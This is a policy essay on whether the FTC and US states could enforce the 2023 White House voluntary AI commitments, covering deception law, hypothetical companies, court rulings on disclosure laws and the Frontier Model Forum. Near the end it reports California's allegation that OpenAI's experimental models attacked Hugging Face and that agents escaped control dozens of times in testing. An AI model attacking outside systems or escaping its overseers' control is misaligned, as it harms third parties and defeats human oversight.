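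That objection holds even if nobody threatened anyone in July. Denton thought the lack of enforcement made the promises harmless, but vague promises can also give officials a great deal of discretion. Zients's promise to use "every lever" could have made companies more worried about that discretion. For example, they promised to keep their model weights "appropriately secure". An official who disliked one of the companies could later decide that its security had been inappropriate, and the company would have no published standard to cite in its defence.

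In R Street's *As AI booms, fear spreads that Biden is undercutting U.S. industry*, Adam Thierer of the free-market think tank predicted that much AI regulation would happen "off the books", through soft law, regulatory intimidation and "jawboning", or informal pressure from officials. He compared the implied threat of regulation to a "sword of Damocles" hanging over the companies.

Denton and the Hudson writers could both have been right, because a government can push companies into making a promise and then fail to enforce it. Only a clear law would address both dangers. Furchtgott-Roth and Arner wrote that, to the extent that AI needed regulating, Congress should pass a law carefully instructing an agency such as the FTC how to do it. They wanted to keep officials from inventing rules, while EPIC and Blumenthal wanted a law because companies could not ignore it.

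## Whether the Federal Trade Commission could enforce the promises

Most of the groups that asked for a law in July 2023 assumed that nobody could enforce the promises as they stood. Several lawyers and academics disagreed. The FTC, the US consumer-protection and competition agency, can already act against companies that mislead their customers, and a company that publicly promises a safety report but never publishes one may have done so. Harold Furchtgott-Roth and Kirk Arner of the Hudson Institute had noticed the same possibility, and it alarmed them.

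### The argument for enforcement

The law firm Kelley Drye made the argument most fully in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"*, published on 25 July 2023, four days after the announcement. The firm accepted the critics' complaints about "wiggle room" and existing practices, but it thought the FTC could still enforce the promises "for what they are". Senior people from all seven companies had publicly affirmed the eight principles at the White House, and Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had then written about them on their websites. The FTC can bring a case against a company that breaks a promise it made to consumers in a privacy policy, a blog post or a public forum, even if the promise was voluntary.

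Kelley Drye considered some of the eight promises more enforceable than others. For example, it said the FTC could immediately act on the promises to test for the listed risks and to report publicly on what a system can and cannot do. It also predicted that the agency "probably will" find ways to enforce the commitments, because officials had repeatedly said their existing powers covered AI, and the press had just revealed an FTC investigation of OpenAI.

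The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine told its clients that the announcement contained no terms on enforcement or compliance, but that breaking a public promise "could expose" a company to a case under Section 5, the part of the FTC Act that forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC had already warned that it would monitor what generative AI companies told the public.

Brandie Nonnecke, the Berkeley policy researcher who defended the commitments, expected the companies' promised testing and reporting to produce extensive documents that the FTC could use as evidence. If a company's own testers found that a model gave worse medical advice to women, and the company then advertised the model as equally reliable for everyone, the test results would be the best evidence against the company.

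The FTC could most easily act against companies that test properly and then misdescribe the results. A company that skips a test has no results, and the commitments do not require companies to keep records or give them to the government. The FTC can demand documents during an investigation, and a company that had promised to test a model would struggle to explain why it had no test records. But careful lawyers may advise their clients to write less down.

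### What the FTC has to prove

The FTC described its test for deception in a 1983 policy statement. ICLE, the International Center for Law & Economics, summarised the test in comments it sent to the agency in 2026. The FTC has to show three things:

1. The company said something, left something out or did something that is likely to mislead consumers.
2. It would mislead a consumer who was acting reasonably in the circumstances. If the company was addressing a particular group, such as hospital managers, the FTC considers a reasonable member of that group.
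3. It is material, which means that it is likely to affect what people buy or how they use a product.

The FTC could easily make a deception case against a company that labeled a padlock "tested by locksmiths" when no locksmith had ever seen it. The label is a claim that an ordinary shopper would believe, and some shoppers would choose the padlock because of it. The FTC would not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

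The FTC judges a statement by its "net impression", the overall message an ordinary person would take from it. Kelley Drye contrasted the ordinary person with a contracts lawyer, who would look for every qualification. According to the firm, this approach had allowed the FTC to bring hundreds of cases over privacy policies that were famously hard to understand. The firm admitted that most of the FTC's privacy cases had ended in settlements, so courts have tested the approach less often than the number of cases suggests.

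The FTC finds it much harder to challenge a company for silence alone. In *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (2026), Kevin Moriarty, a lawyer who had advised FTC chair Lina Khan, described an old case against the tractor maker International Harvester. FTC staff argued that offering a product for sale implied that it was reasonably safe. The commissioners refused to call this deception because that would have expanded the concept "virtually without limits". They did allow an unfairness claim, based on injuries from fuel that spurted out of the tractors.

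The commitments could make it easier for the FTC to act against a company that releases an untested model. If the company had signed them, the FTC could at least argue that its promise to test was deceptive. Without such a promise, the FTC would probably have to prove unfairness, which requires substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that the product's benefits do not outweigh.

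### The privacy cases

The closest precedents concern companies that falsely claimed to follow voluntary privacy rules. Under the Safe Harbor programme, and later its replacement, Privacy Shield, American companies could receive personal data from the European Union if they declared that they followed a set of privacy principles. Joining was optional, but Kelley Drye pointed out that the FTC had brought numerous cases against companies that falsely claimed to comply. In 2014, for example, the agency settled charges with fourteen companies over Safe Harbor. The firm also cited cases in which companies had claimed to follow the advertising industry's own rules.

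These cases show that a voluntary promise can have legal consequences, but they are a weaker guide to whether the FTC would win a case over the AI commitments. The fourteen companies had said they held a current Safe Harbor certification, which officials could check against a government list. Nobody keeps a list of AI models that have passed their promised tests, and the commitments do not define what counts as passing. The privacy promises also concerned customers' own data, so it was easy to see why customers might care about them.

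Each state also has a law against unfair and deceptive practices, often called a UDAP law, which Kelley Drye considered "virtually identical" to the FTC's authority. A state attorney general can therefore bring a case that the FTC has decided not to bring.

### A missing report

Suppose Alder, one of the imaginary companies in the earlier example about scope, signed the July text and in January 2024 released a flagship model more powerful than anything on the market. The model is in scope under any reading of "current". Alder sells access to it but never publishes the promised report.

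To establish what Alder said, the FTC would probably start with the fact sheet, in which the companies commit to "publicly reporting their AI systems' capabilities, limitations", and suitable uses, with no exceptions. But the White House wrote the fact sheet, and Alder could argue that it is responsible only for its own statements. The agency would have a better case if Alder had published the promises itself, as OpenAI did.

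Alder could then reply that it had made the promise to the government and not to its customers, but some of the wording suggests otherwise. In the White House text of the reporting promise, companies acknowledge that "users should understand the known capabilities and limitations" of the systems they use. Because the stated purpose is to help users understand those systems, it is fairly easy to treat this as a promise to users.

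Alder could also argue that a statement about how the country should manage AI was political speech, which the Constitution protects more strongly than advertising. ICLE urged the FTC to distinguish political speech from advertising before using its deception powers against AI companies. Alder's argument would be stronger for a speech at the White House than for a page that its sales staff sent to customers.

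**Was the statement misleading?** Alder may have sincerely intended to publish the report when it made the promise in July 2023, and a company that later changes its plans has not necessarily lied. The FTC would do better to focus on what Alder's website said after the release. If the promise was still there in March 2024, a reader could reasonably conclude that Alder was publishing reports on its important new models, which was no longer true. Alder might claim that the report was only late, since the text sets no deadline, but that excuse would become less believable with each month.

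The scope clause would not excuse Alder, because its flagship outperformed every other model on the market. It might protect Birch, the other imaginary company, whose March flagship falls outside the July text if the frontier moves with each release.

The FTC could answer that ordinary readers understood the fact sheet to cover all of a company's AI systems. The net impression matters most here because few people would open a second document to look for an exception. The argument would be weaker if Birch had reproduced the detailed text as OpenAI did, with the scope clause above the list of promises. Readers would then have had a fair chance to see the limit, although they might still not have known which models it excluded.

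The FTC often presumes that an explicit claim is material, meaning likely to affect a customer's choice, as ICLE noted, but a company can challenge this. A hospital deciding whether to let staff use Alder's model would want to know its limitations and might prefer a supplier that had promised to publish them, but a student using a free chatbot for an essay has probably never heard of the promise. The agency could look for contracts, sales presentations or customer surveys that mentioned the commitments. If it found none, Alder could plausibly say that the missing report had not changed anyone's decision.

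The FTC could order a company to stop misrepresenting its safety practices, or ask a court to do so. Getting money for customers would be harder. The FTC regularly used Section 13(b) of the FTC Act to ask courts for refunds until 2021, when the Supreme Court ruled in AMG Capital Management v. FTC that the section did not allow courts to award them. The agency can still seek money for customers under another section after obtaining a final administrative order, but it must then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

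The FTC can generally seek civil penalties if a company breaks an earlier order or a specific FTC rule. In one case Kelley Drye cited, Google paid $22.5 million in 2012 because it was already under a privacy order. Alder is not under an earlier order, and the FTC has no rule about AI safety reports. Even if a court could order refunds, it would have to decide how much less the model was worth without the report, and the difference might be very small.

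Alder could probably also comply with an order by deleting the promise. Deception law forbids Alder from falsely telling customers that it publishes safety reports, but doesn't require it to publish them. Under the detailed text, companies only "intend" the promises to last until Congress or regulators act, so Alder could announce that its intentions had changed. This would embarrass the company and might upset some customers, but it would not get the report published.

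The FTC would therefore have a reasonable case against Alder if the company had repeated the promise to its customers, but a weak one if only the White House had published it. Either way, the case would most likely end in a settlement, with Alder paying little and agreeing to be more careful about what it said.

### Promises that outsiders cannot check

A missing report is about the easiest breach to prove. Most of the other promises would give the FTC more trouble.

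The FTC could say that a company had broken its red-teaming promise if the company ran no tests for biological risk. But if the company spent two days on tests that would have taken competent testers two months, it could reply that it had given the subject the "significant attention" it promised. The agency would then need experts to say what reasonable customers had expected, and in 2023 the experts disagreed about this.

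Outsiders cannot see how well a company protects its model weights, so the FTC might learn about poor security only after a theft or from an employee. It would then have to show that the promise was material to customers, which is difficult because a stolen model mainly endangers other people. A bank that uses the company's chatbot, for example, gets the same service whether or not somebody has copied the weights.

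Deception law is poorly suited to frontier AI because it protects people who buy or use a product in reliance on what the company tells them. The gravest risks the commitments address, such as help with biological weapons, mostly threaten people who have never dealt with the company. An FTC case could still protect those people indirectly by making the company more careful, but the agency would have to argue that the company misled its customers.

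The vaguest promises, on societal research and society's great challenges, are close to unenforceable. A court might treat them as puffery, the legal term for boasts too general for anyone to rely on. ICLE classified the description of xAI's chatbot Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion" as puffery.

### What the FTC had learned from privacy

On 19 September 2023, a week after the second group of companies signed the White House commitments, Levine, the head of the FTC's consumer-protection bureau, gave a speech about self-regulation and AI. Much of what he said in *A Progress Report on Key Priorities, and a Warning on AI Self-Regulation* (Levine, 2023) applied to the commitments, though he did not mention them.

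Samuel Levine thought self-regulation could work if it had clear objectives, an independent body to make and enforce the rules, and an outside enforcer such as the FTC with a clear law to apply. His example was the National Advertising Division, the industry body he was addressing, which hears complaints about misleading advertisements. Companies use it to challenge their competitors' claims, knowing that the FTC can step in. He saw no similar arrangement for AI, nor even a consensus on the objectives for transparency or for reporting a system's limitations.

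The FTC had already tried to protect the public by enforcing companies' own promises. In 2000 the commissioners voted 3–2 to ask Congress for an online privacy law. Less than eighteen months later they abandoned the request, citing the progress of self-regulation, and focused on making companies follow their own privacy policies. Levine called these choices "grave mistakes" in his speech. Industry's efforts to regulate itself had accelerated while a law seemed possible and collapsed once the FTC stopped asking for one. The agency asked again a decade later, but Congress still had not acted when Levine spoke.

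He also described firm after firm rewriting its privacy policy so it could collect more data for generative AI. This supports the worry that Alder might delete its promise. When the law only requires companies to be honest about what they do, they can comply by changing what they say. But withdrawing a promise made beside a president would attract more attention than changing a privacy policy.

### What the FTC did next

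No public FTC or state case appears to rest on the commitments. The FTC's investigation of OpenAI cannot have arisen from them, because the press reported it eight days before the companies signed. Kelley Drye predicted that the agency would probably find ways to enforce the promises, but that has not happened so far.

In January 2024 the FTC warned companies that sell access to AI models that they had to honour commitments to customers "regardless of how or where the commitment was made", according to MediaPost's *FTC Warns AI Companies To Keep Privacy Promises*. Crowell & Moring's *Need a reminder about AI privacy compliance* similarly advised clients that a company's commitments were not limited to its terms of service. This supports the view that a promise on a website can count as a commitment. But the warning was mainly about customers' data, and its reference to commitments "to customers"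 leaves open whether promises made to a president count too.

The agency's priorities changed after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. In its AI Action Plan that July, his administration told the FTC to review investigations started under Biden to make sure they did not "unduly burden AI innovation", and to reconsider existing orders.

The best-known result concerned Rytr, which sold an AI writing service. Under Biden, the FTC had objected that subscribers could use it to produce large numbers of fake customer reviews, and Rytr had agreed to an order to stop offering a review-writing service. The FTC cancelled the order in December 2025. DiResta (2026) explained in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* that the commissioners no longer thought the original complaint described a violation of Section 5, because it had not alleged that Rytr deceived anyone or had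 reason to know its users would. Christopher Mufarrige, who then led the consumer-protection bureau, objected to condemning a technology because it "potentially could be used in a problematic manner", according to JD Supra's *FTC Dismissal of Settlement with AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus*.

The reversal does not undermine the argument about the commitments, because Rytr's alleged fault was selling a tool that other people might misuse. A signatory that broke its promise would have made the misleading statement itself. The FTC has continued to bring cases of that kind against AI companies, as DiResta's survey from August 2026 shows:

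| Company | What it allegedly told customers | What the FTC alleged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A media conglomerate and two marketing firms | Their "Active Listening" service chose advertisements using conversations near smart devices | It used no voice data and resold email lists | Proposed payments of $880,000, $25,000 and $25,000 |
| FBA Machine | AI-powered online shops would earn buyers a substantial income | Buyers lost more than $15 million | A proposed $15.7 million judgment, partly suspended |
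| Workado | Its detector of AI-written text used a wide range of training material | The model mainly suited academic writing | An order against unsupported claims |
| Air AI | Buyers would probably earn a lot, and could get refunds | The claims were false or unsupported | A proposed $18 million judgment and sales restrictions |

In each case, a company made a specific claim to potential customers. The payments also show that the commission can still obtain money after the Supreme Court's decision, since companies may agree to pay in a settlement and some conduct breaks rules that carry penalties. But none of these companies was accused of breaking a promise about safety testing, and the large sums came from schemes in which people had lost their savings or paid for worthless products.

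The FTC has also looked at the safety of larger companies' products. Benesch, another law firm, described an inquiry into how Alphabet, Meta, Snap, OpenAI and others evaluate the risks of children using chatbots as companions. The FTC had not filed a complaint when the firm wrote.

### The 2026 proposal on AI outputs

On 1 July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement that would apply deception law to AI more aggressively, though for a different purpose. According to Inside Privacy (2026), the agency was worried about companies secretly steering a model's answers towards ideological or other aims. The FTC reasoned that because companies market their systems as accurate and objective, customers reasonably expect companies to try to make them so. A company could therefore deceive customers by designing a model for some other aim without telling them. Honest mistakes caused by the limits of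 the technology would generally not count as deception.

ICLE objected that the FTC had not identified the material statement a deception case normally needs. The large developers do not promise perfect accuracy or neutrality, and most warn users about errors. OpenAI, for instance, has said that accuracy "will never reach 100%". Disliking a model's answer does not show that its developer broke a promise. EFF (2026), a digital-rights group, joined Fight for the Future and others in asking the FTC to withdraw the proposal. The groups supported action against real deception but opposed letting the government dictate what private speakers may say.

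Moriarty read the proposal as a rule about companies' claims about their models, not about the models' output. On that reading, a company could give its chatbot any politics it liked, provided it did not suggest otherwise. He thought the FTC was relying on implied promises much like the one the commissioners had rejected in *International Harvester*. If they were now willing to rely on such promises for political bias, a later commission could do the same for data security or other reasonable user expectations.

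The proposal would make a case over the 2023 commitments easier in two ways. An explicit promise to test a model is much clearer than an implied promise of neutrality. The FTC also said that a company cannot change customers' expectations with a disclosure buried in fine print, and a scope clause in a second document seems similar. ICLE's objection would not protect a signatory that broke a definite promise, because ICLE accepted that the FTC may investigate whether AI companies "honor their concrete representations".

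The present FTC may not want to bring such a case. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, had earlier dissented when the agency referred a complaint about Snap's chatbot to the Justice Department. He said the complaint's use of Section 5 was wrong and conflicted with the First Amendment. The complaint is not public, so it is hard to know exactly what he objected to.

### What the states did

State attorneys general have gone further than the FTC in applying consumer law to safety claims. Utah, Texas and Arkansas sued Snap, alleging that it had described its My AI chatbot as safe and suitable for young people. According to Moriarty, the states said the chatbot had advised users on hiding alcohol and drugs from a parent. He considered these cases "very straightforward applications of deception law". Snap had made its claims about a product that families were using, so the states avoided the main difficulties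 of a case over the White House commitments.

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) relies on marketing that presented ChatGPT as safe for teenagers and on Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". It also objects that the advertisements did not mention that ChatGPT makes mistakes. This marketing supports a deception case better than the White House commitments do, because OpenAI addressed it directly to possible users. Florida is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). A first offender can therefore face penalties under state law that the FTC usually cannot seek.

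California's suit against OpenAI is closer to the subject of the commitments. The state filed it in November 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face that July. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured customers and the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, and calls those statements misleading. The complaint's introduction does not mention the 2023 commitments.

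The commitments would have been of limited use to California in any case. OpenAI had promised to red-team major public releases, but the models that attacked Hugging Face were experimental versions. Its promise to protect unreleased weights covers theft and leaks, not attacks by a model on others during testing. OpenAI's later, more specific assurances about its test environments fit the incident much better.

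In addition to alleging deception, California accused OpenAI of being a public nuisance. That claim concerns danger to the community and does not depend on anyone having read a company's promises, so it still applies if the people most at risk are not customers. The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) argued that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments". According to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), the state wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the disputed conduct. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

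The dispute has also tested Nonnecke's hope that safety work would leave useful evidence. Smalley (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than eighty times during testing. California nonetheless accuses the company of answering subpoenas with blog posts, public information and heavily edited messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* reports that fifteen states had separately demanded more transparency about the incident. If investigators with subpoenas have this much difficulty getting records, the FTC could not count on finding clear records of a broken promise.

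California had more success in 2025, when OpenAI needed the state's cooperation to reorganise its business. The attorney general had spent a year and a half investigating the plan because it involved charitable assets. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Rob Bonta said that negotiations had produced concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized". The White House had no comparable legal hold over the seven companies it negotiated with in 2023.

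Since January 2026, a California law has also required large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. The state can enforce it without showing that a safety promise influenced a customer. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that a watchdog group soon accused OpenAI of breaking the law with a new model, which the company denied. They disagreed about whether OpenAI had complied, since the law had already established the duty.

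## The defence of the promises as a quick interim step

In July 2023, no American regulator had a law to enforce against AI developers like the one California later passed on safety frameworks. Defenders of the commitments mostly compared them with what the government could realistically have done that summer, rather than with a well-designed law. They gave several separate reasons, so a defender could be right that the White House acted quickly but wrong that Congress could not have done better.

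### Speed

Daniel Castro and Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy group, welcomed the announcement in a statement published by the think tank ITIF. They argued that soft law "can be created and refined much faster" than new laws and regulations. They also thought officials could oversee frontier models without slowing innovation by working closely with their developers. They wanted the administration to keep adjusting the commitments as the risks changed.

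The evidence supports the defenders' claim that officials can create soft law quickly. The White House announced the commitments in July 2023, eleven weeks after Vice President Harris met with the chief executives. By comparison, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that California enacted a law on AI training data in September 2024 and set the first deadline for January 2026. That took fifteen months, not counting the time legislators spent on the bill.

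The evidence on refining is more mixed. Officials rewrote the scope clause within eight weeks, which Congress could hardly have done. But the new clause applied only to the eight companies that signed in September, and the first seven kept their looser threshold. Officials can improve the terms for new signatories more easily than they can reopen a signed deal.

Although the companies signed quickly, some of their promises did not apply right away. According to the fact sheet, which CNAS reproduced line by line, the companies had chosen to undertake the commitments "immediately". But the promises to red-team models and publish reports did not apply until a company built a model more powerful than GPT-4, and the watermarking promise did not apply until a company had developed a watermark.

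Jeff Zients, Biden's chief of staff, thought speed was a reason to start with promises. Castro and Omaar thought it was a reason to prefer them to regulation, and did not treat the commitments as a stopgap. They wanted Biden to encourage allies to follow his lead, and the European Union in particular to avoid "heavy-handed regulations" such as its proposed AI Act. Michael Depp of CNAS found it "conspicuous" that no other country had issued similar commitments, although the White House had consulted twenty governments. This was weak evidence that none would, because only three days had passed since the announcement.

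### Coverage

Tim Fist considered the seven companies' signatures "a meaningful development" because the group included most of the companies able to build a frontier model. If only a handful of companies can do something dangerous, a promise from each of them comes close to a rule for the whole industry.

This works only while few companies build frontier models. A law on frontier models would apply to a new developer as soon as it built one, but the White House had to persuade each newcomer separately, and Elon Musk's xAI had not joined in July. Theft could also put a frontier model outside the commitments, because someone who stole a signatory's model weights would have promised nothing. Fist's colleague Bill Drexel warned that newer frontier labs in particular might not fully recognise how hard China would try to steal their models. If he was right, the promise to protect weights mattered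 most for young companies such as Anthropic, Inflection and OpenAI, which had less experience of defending themselves against spies than Microsoft or Google.

### What Congress could have done

Brandie Nonnecke, a policy researcher at Berkeley, expected the EU to pass a comprehensive AI law soon. She argued that party politics often blocked such laws in the United States and that free-market thinking was strong there, so the commitments "may well be the strongest possible steps" for holding AI companies accountable. Republicans controlled the House of Representatives at the time and Democrats controlled the Senate, so any federal law needed votes from both parties.

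The first of the two claims in her argument is that Congress was not going to pass an AI law that summer. This is hard to dispute, since Senators Blumenthal and Hawley did not publish even the framework for their bill until September. Drexel wrote of international controls that governments have often needed near misses before they found the political will to restrain a dangerous technology. If that is also true of Congress, officials who want to act before an accident may have little to work with except promises.

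The other claim, that the promises were as strong as the White House could have made them, is much less certain. A divided Congress did not stop officials from asking for dates, progress reports or outside audits. The companies might have refused, but there is no public record that anyone asked. Nonnecke's argument also leaves out the states. California's legislature was not divided, and in 2023 its governor signed two laws requiring large companies to publish information about their effects on the climate and the climate risks they faced. Those laws later became important to another part of her defence.

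### Whether a disclosure law would survive in court

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Nonnecke argued that a law forcing AI companies to publish data or open their models to outsiders might therefore fail in court, or at least get "tied up in lengthy legal proceedings". Voluntary promises avoid this problem because the government isn't forcing companies to speak.

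Her precedent was a case about political advertising. After Russia tried to influence the 2016 election, Maryland passed a law for websites that carried political advertisements and had at least 100,000 American visitors a month. These websites had to publish each advertisement's buyer and price within 48 hours of the sale, and keep records of other details, such as the intended audience, for the state to inspect. The Washington Post, the Baltimore Sun and several smaller newspapers sued.

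They won in the Fourth Circuit's *The Washington Post v. David McManus, Jr* (2019), a decision by the federal appeals court that covers Maryland. Nonnecke described the court as having struck the law down, but the decision was narrower than that:

- The judges upheld a preliminary injunction, which is a temporary order based on who will probably win the case.
- They considered the law only as it applied to the newspapers that had sued, and expressly left social media aside.
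- The law singled out political speech, which the First Amendment protects most strongly.
- It put the burden on websites that carried other people's advertisements. A website could escape the burden by refusing political advertisements, and Google had already stopped taking them in Maryland.
- Maryland could not name a single political advertisement on a news site that a foreign buyer had paid for.

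*McManus* is a weak precedent for the commitments as a whole, because an AI company that reports on its own model is describing a product it made, the subject is not an election campaign, and the duty gives the company no reason to turn away anyone else's speech. But an AI company could use parts of the reasoning against a law that required it to send its test results only to the government. The judges held that making someone state a fact burdens speech just as making them state an opinion does, and they applied this to the records for state officials as well as to the public notices.

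The judges also rejected Maryland's argument that an imperfect law was the best it could do within constitutional limits. Defenders of the commitments could reasonably say that something was better than nothing, but a state cannot use that argument to save a law that restricts speech.

### Later rulings on disclosure laws

Whether a compulsory disclosure law survives a court challenge depends largely on how strictly the court reviews it. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) describe three standards in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*. Under strict scrutiny, the government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws survive. Courts can apply two easier tests to commercial speech, such as advertising. The intermediate test requires the law to directly serve a substantial interest and go no further than necessary. Most disclosure laws pass the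 easiest test, named after the case *Zauderer*, which allows the government to require factual, uncontroversial statements if they are reasonably related to its purpose and not too burdensome.

The main rulings since Nonnecke wrote come from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, or from a trial court below it.

| California law | What companies have to disclose | Result so far |
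|---|---|---|
| AB 587, on social media | How they moderate hate speech, misinformation and similar material | Blocked in 2024 |
| A law on children's safety online | The risks their products pose to children, and what they are doing about them | Blocked |
| SB 253, on emissions | Emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy | In force |
| SB 253, on emissions | Indirect emissions, such as those of their suppliers | Blocked in November 2026 |
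| SB 261, on climate risk | Financial risks they face from climate change | Blocked |
| AB 2013, on AI | Summaries of their training data | In force while an appeal continues |

In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit reversed a lower court that had let California enforce AB 587. The following February, according to Tech Policy Press, the state agreed in a settlement that the law's moderation provisions violated the First Amendment.

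AB 2013 is the only AI law in the table. Musk's xAI asked a court to block it, arguing that California was forcing it to speak and reveal trade secrets. Judge Jesus Bernal refused in March 2026. He applied the intermediate test and found that the company had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). But he warned that xAI might still win once the case had developed further. The Ninth Circuit heard the company's appeal on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November.

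The outcome could affect much more than training data. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reported that a broad ruling for xAI could threaten the safety-reporting laws in California, New York and Illinois. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer at a group supporting California, thought the state would probably win but complained that repeated requests for injunctions could leave AI laws "pausing or possibly unpausing unpredictably". Some free-speech specialists also want the state to win. The Knight Institute, which works on First Amendment cases, asked for a relaxed standard for laws that give the public accurate information about commercial products, in a brief described in its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026).

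Nonnecke was therefore right that companies would challenge disclosure laws in court and sometimes win. She was less right about delay, at least for AI. Developers have had to publish training-data summaries since January 2026, even though the lawsuit over that requirement began before it took effect.

The November climate ruling suggests which AI disclosures are most at risk. The judges allowed California to require companies to report their own emissions but blocked the reports on climate-related financial risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026). Sokhansanj and Arnold had already advised legislators to ask companies for facts about their products and to avoid asking for judgements on contested subjects. A law based on the sixth commitment could require both mainly factual disclosures, such as a model's scores on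 particular tests, and judgements, such as an assessment of the model's effects on fairness and bias. A court might well treat a required assessment of this kind like the climate-risk reports.

The First Amendment argument is much weaker against laws covering the other promises. A law requiring companies to test their models or protect their model weights would mainly regulate conduct rather than speech. Even for public reports, the promises avoid a constitutional challenge only because companies are free to abandon them.

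Nonnecke has since become senior director of policy at Americans for Responsible Innovation, one of the organisations that signed a brief defending AB 2013. This is consistent with her 2023 argument that promises were more likely than mandates to produce transparency "now".

### The Frontier Model Forum

Nonnecke's last main argument was that the commitments would help competitors work together. AI companies are secretive, but their systems often have the same weaknesses, so a trick that gets past one chatbot's safeguards may also work on a rival's.

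The first visible result of the July announcement was a body intended for this kind of cooperation. On 26 July Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum to support safety research, identify good practices and share knowledge with governments, academics and campaign groups. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023), it would begin by building a public library of tests for frontier models. It would also set up secure ways for companies and governments to exchange information about risks, using methods from cybersecurity, where researchers usually warn the maker of a faulty product before telling the public. The forum also aimed to support AI applications that address climate change, cancer and cyber threats, which closely matches the eighth commitment.

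The forum's founders had not yet written a charter or arranged funding, and they planned to choose an advisory board over the following months. They said they would consult campaign groups and governments on the forum's design, but only organisations that developed and deployed frontier models could become members. The forum defined frontier models as those that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". No existing model could meet that definition if it were read literally, so the founders presumably meant something looser.

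Amazon, Inflection and Meta, three of the seven signatories, were not among the forum's founders. Ee and O'Brien did not know whether the three companies would join but thought they could still share information less formally. None of the three had broken a promise, since the second commitment set no deadline and allowed a company to join another forum. Meta's absence probably mattered most. It published the weights of some of its most advanced models, so it had experience of safety problems that the founders, which mostly kept their weights private, did not. The membership rules would also have excluded several companies that signed in September, such as Adobe and Salesforce, unless they began to build frontier models.

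Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members of what may be*, described the forum as a trade organisation that would try to shape new regulations, and suggested that the AI industry might have formed its first real lobbying group. In their announcement, the founders promised to share knowledge with policymakers but did not mention lobbying for particular laws. The forum could influence laws without lobbying. If its library became the best available set of safety tests, legislators would be tempted to adopt them, and the companies would have helped to decide what counted as safe.

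### Support with conditions

Several people supported the commitments only as part of something larger, including Paul Scharre of CNAS, who wanted binding rules to follow. Abhishek Gupta, the founder of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, thought it too easy to dismiss them as "ethics washing", or using talk of ethics to avoid real change. In *Moving the needle on the voluntary AI commitments to the White House*, Gupta argued that the reports and audits companies produced would help other organisations learn how to use AI responsibly. But he wanted a timeline that kept up with product releases, and he noted that the commitments left out the environmental impact of large models, which few others had mentioned. He expected the promises to have more effect once an executive order and legislation supported them.

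David Morar and Prem Trivedi of New America's Open Technology Institute gave the fullest account of what companies would have to do to make the promises effective. Besides the target dates, audits and agreed consequences they had asked for, they wanted academics and campaign groups to help write the standards that would turn the promises into practice. The July text mentioned consulting such groups only for safety standards, and let the companies decide when to do so. Morar and Trivedi were surprised that the section on trust did not mention consultation, which they considered essential there. They worried that outsiders would only be able to react to companies' reports after publication.

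They accepted that consultation might slow companies down, which conflicts with defending the promises as a quick step, but they expected it to produce more credible standards that Congress and regulators could later use. For instance, a company that agreed a bias test with civil-rights groups might need several more months than one that wrote the test itself, but legislators would have more reason to trust the result.

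Morar and Trivedi also thought that federal legislation could take a long time, so companies should set themselves rules stricter than any law they expected. They doubted that companies would do this without outside pressure. They still wanted Congress to pass laws on algorithmic fairness and a privacy law that limited how much data companies could collect.

### A building block or a blocker

Ee and O'Brien wrote that it was not yet clear whether the commitments would be "a building block for or a blocker to regulation". Supporters such as Scharre had justified weak promises partly by what would follow, so their argument depended on the commitments being a building block.

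If the defenders were right, later laws should contain the same duties in a stricter form. A company that had promised to report on its important new models would have to do so by a deadline, and a regulator could fine it if it failed. Officials would use tests that companies had developed to keep their promises, perhaps from the forum's library. The promises might also help a law survive in court, since a company that had volunteered to publish safety reports would find it awkward to argue that publishing them was too burdensome. Companies would also keep their promises until such a law took effect, as the detailed text intended.

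Those who feared the commitments would block legislation would expect opponents of new bills to cite them as proof that no law was needed. They would expect any law Congress did pass to copy the promises along with their gaps, such as the July scope clause and the freedom to release a model that had done badly in testing. Companies would lose interest in the promises once the threat of a law faded, as they had with online privacy after the FTC stopped asking Congress to act. American officials might also present the commitments as a reason for Europe to weaken its AI Act, which Castro and Omaar would have counted as a success.

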